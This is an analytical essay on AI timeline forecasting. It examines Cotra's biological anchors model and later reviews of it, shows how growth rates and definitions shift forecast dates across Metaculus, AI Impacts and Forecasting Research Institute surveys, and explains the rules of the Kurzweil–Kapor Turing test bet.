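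| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Every nervous system since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

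The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. The three horizon anchors, which together have the most weight, differ in how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. The effect of a change is clear at once in a program learning to complete sentences, but might take years to show in one learning to run a company. Cotra considered this her largest source of uncertainty, and it concerns training methods more than the brain.

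Even the anchors of Cotra's that look most biological depend on her judgement of how well engineers can match nature. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years. Her lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

In a 2026 comment reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph criticised the evidence for such adjustments. Cotra had estimated that machines were about 300 times worse than the brain, using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He pointed out that most of these comparisons have little to do with the learning algorithms of 2020, and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. This is a serious objection, because she needed to estimate the gap between brains and the algorithms of that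 year.

Cotra then estimated how quickly the required computing would become affordable. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that after 2025 spending on the largest training runs would double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. From these estimates, she calculated an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

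### How much does the brain estimate matter?

A simplified version of the calculation needs only three numbers. R is the computing that training requires, C is what the largest training run used in 2020, and g is the factor by which effective computing, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows each year. Then

year = 2020 + log(R / C) / log(g).

GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra's rates for prices, algorithms and spending are yearly factors of about 1.32, 1.32 and 1.41, which multiply to 2.5. With her medium-horizon anchor, R / C is 3 × 10¹¹, so the calculation gives 2020 + 11.48 / 0.40, or about 2049. The last column of the next table uses the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI later measured.

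| Training requirement | Year at 2.5-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ (lifetime) | 2033 | 2025 |
| 3 × 10³⁴ (medium horizon) | 2049 | 2031 |
| 3 × 10³⁵ (ten times higher) | 2051 | 2032 |
| 10³⁷ (long horizon) | 2055 | 2034 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 2065 | 2037 |

Multiplying the requirement by ten delays the date by two and a half years at the slower growth rate and by one year at the faster one. Changing the growth rate moves the date for the same anchor by 18 years. Even if Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation were a hundred times too low, correcting it would shift the date much less than correcting a wrong growth rate.

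The choice of anchor can shift the forecast by decades, because the anchors differ by up to a factor of 10¹³. At the slower rate, the anchors give dates from 2033 to 2065. The lifetime anchor with the faster rate gives 2025, but nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution happened that year, so that anchor now looks too low.

The formula also assumes that growth never slows. Cotra was right to cap spending, since no company can keep increasing its budget at this rate for decades. A cap matters most for the highest anchors because they take longest to reach.

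### What the reviews found

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander writes that the general approach of Cotra's forecast held up well, but its date now looks about 20 years too late. He attributes the error mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, but later measurements put the figure at about 200 percent.

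Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. She relied mostly on one study, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet's accuracy at recognising images halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on an image test but not on a goal nobody has reached. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

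The simplified calculation mostly supports Alexander. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress, from a yearly factor of 1.32 to 3.0, brings the medium-horizon date forward from 2049 to 2035. But correcting only the growth in physical computing, from about 1.9 to Epoch AI's 3.6, brings it forward almost as far, to 2037. The calculation probably exaggerates Cotra's error about physical computing, because it leaves out the rapid increase she expected before 2025. Alexander gives her estimate of total growth as 3.6-fold a year, but the rates in her report multiply to about 2.5.

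Tom Davidson published an extended version of her model in 2023 that lets AI speed up its own development. Two years later, John Crox updated it with Epoch AI's figures and got a date of about 2030. The faster growth in those figures moved the date from 2040 to late 2034 on its own. The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate that 2024 models could already automate a few percent of AI research.

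Alexander thinks the brain anchors hardly affected the result, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and using only the anchor for a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the date. That is true of Cotra's weighted average, but putting all the weight on one extreme anchor would have given a very different date.

He also argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do tasks that take people hours and is still not AGI. But he confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures the length of the tasks a trained model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for useful feedback during training. Language models train mostly by predicting the next word, with immediate feedback, and they can now do tasks that take people hours, which if anything makes a short training horizon more plausible.

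Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, was among the critics who objected to the whole method. He argued in 2021 that the brain's computing is a poor guide to what a machine will need, and that a new approach might succeed before the old one did. Alexander replies that progress has been smooth and measurable so far, as Cotra expected, but he credits Yudkowsky with predicting that her date was too late.

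A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had influenced Cotra's forecast, and that she would have adjusted some other input if her estimate for algorithms had been higher. Alexander replied that she had used the only suitable study available. The commenter pointed out that she later found about five other reasons for an earlier date, so the model could have given a different answer. Nobody can test what she would have done, but the suspicion is hard to dismiss because the model has so many uncertain inputs.

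Some newer forecasters no longer base their estimates on the brain. AI Futures, a forecasting group, extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective computing power an "Automated Coder" would need. It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a forecast depends on AI measurements and the definition of the target, so a discovery about neurons would not change it.

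### How the definition moves the date

In 2022, Cotra brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to about 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* lists a lower bar for "transformative" as one of the main reasons, so part of the change came from the definition rather than from news about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* presents her forecast as a date for human-level AI, and Alexander's 2026 review presents it as a date for AGI, though she used neither term. But a machine could match people at every mental task and still take years to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

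In January 2026, Cotra estimated the chances of several AI milestones by the end of the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She gave 10 percent to AI that automates nearly all AI research, 5 percent to AI that outperforms top human experts and 2.5 percent to AI that can sustain itself without people. The forecaster and deadline are the same, so the fourfold difference between the highest and lowest estimates comes entirely from the definition. A month later, she wrote on the blog that her predictions about software engineering already felt much too conservative.

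Forecasts by groups are harder to compare because they differ in several ways at once. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, asks about two kinds of AI. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at major AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts, along with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in past forecasting competitions.

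| Forecast | What AI has to do | Answers from | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass a Turing test, a language test and a school maths exam, and learn one video game | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a model car | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 |
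| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | April–May 2026 | 2050 |

Metaculus has the cleanest comparison of definitions, because both dates come from the same site in the same month, with 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters each. The harder definition adds about four years. Much of that may be due to the model car test, since language models already answer questions and write programs well but robots remain clumsy. The easier question also has peculiar requirements, since the AI has to explore all 24 rooms of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play, and the same system has to pass the other tests. A company could have a more useful AI for years without training it to do this.

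Forecasts depend on who is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters the same question at the same time, and their medians were three years apart. Forecasts also depend on the survey date. Researchers' median for machines that can do every task was 2047 in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and 2042 in December 2024, a shift of five years in little more than a year. A survey today might give an even earlier date.

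The institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median chance of that is 80 percent. An expert who holds both median views gives AGI only a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050, so the unconditional median, the year when that chance reaches 50 percent, must be later. Leaving out the condition makes the panel look more confident than it is.

The institute's experts expect AGI eight years later than AI Impacts' researchers do, and the difference in definitions alone can't easily explain the gap. AI Impacts requires that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which includes physical work that the institute mostly leaves out. Its survey is also more than a year older. Both differences should make AI Impacts' date the later one. The institute does set a higher standard for mental work, but the two groups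 probably also differ in their membership and in how they interpret the question.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers shows how much interpretation can matter. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task, and also when they would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers' median forecast for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks.

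The survey assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't be due to different kinds of people. It also asked both groups to consider when the machines would be feasible, not when they would be adopted. But those who got the occupation question had first thought about particular jobs, including one that might be among the last to be automated. People can more easily imagine what a machine would get wrong in a particular job, such as surgery, than in "every task". The institute's definition also refers to occupations, which may be one reason its dates are late.

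### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

Kurzweil and Kapor tried to avoid such ambiguity by writing detailed rules for their bet. They made the bet in 2002 on Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the long-term future, and $20,000 will go to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor wins if no computer passes their version of the Turing test by the end of 2029.

Three judges each exchange typed messages with four contestants, one computer and three people, for two hours per contestant. That makes 24 hours of conversation. Contestants may lie about their lives, so the computer can invent a childhood. To win the bet for Kurzweil, it has to meet two conditions:

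1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the four contestants from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The ranking makes the test hard enough that even a perfect imitation of a person could fail. If the judges can't tell the computer from the people and rank everyone at random, the computer is as likely as anyone else to end up in the top half. Ties count in its favour, so it would meet the second condition only somewhat more than half the time.

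Kapor argued that people learn what they know by living in a body, with senses and emotions, and that a machine could not learn enough of this from reading to pass a long interrogation. The bet's rules exclude computers that contain biological neurons but allow simulated ones, so either a brain emulation or a language model could win it for Kurzweil.
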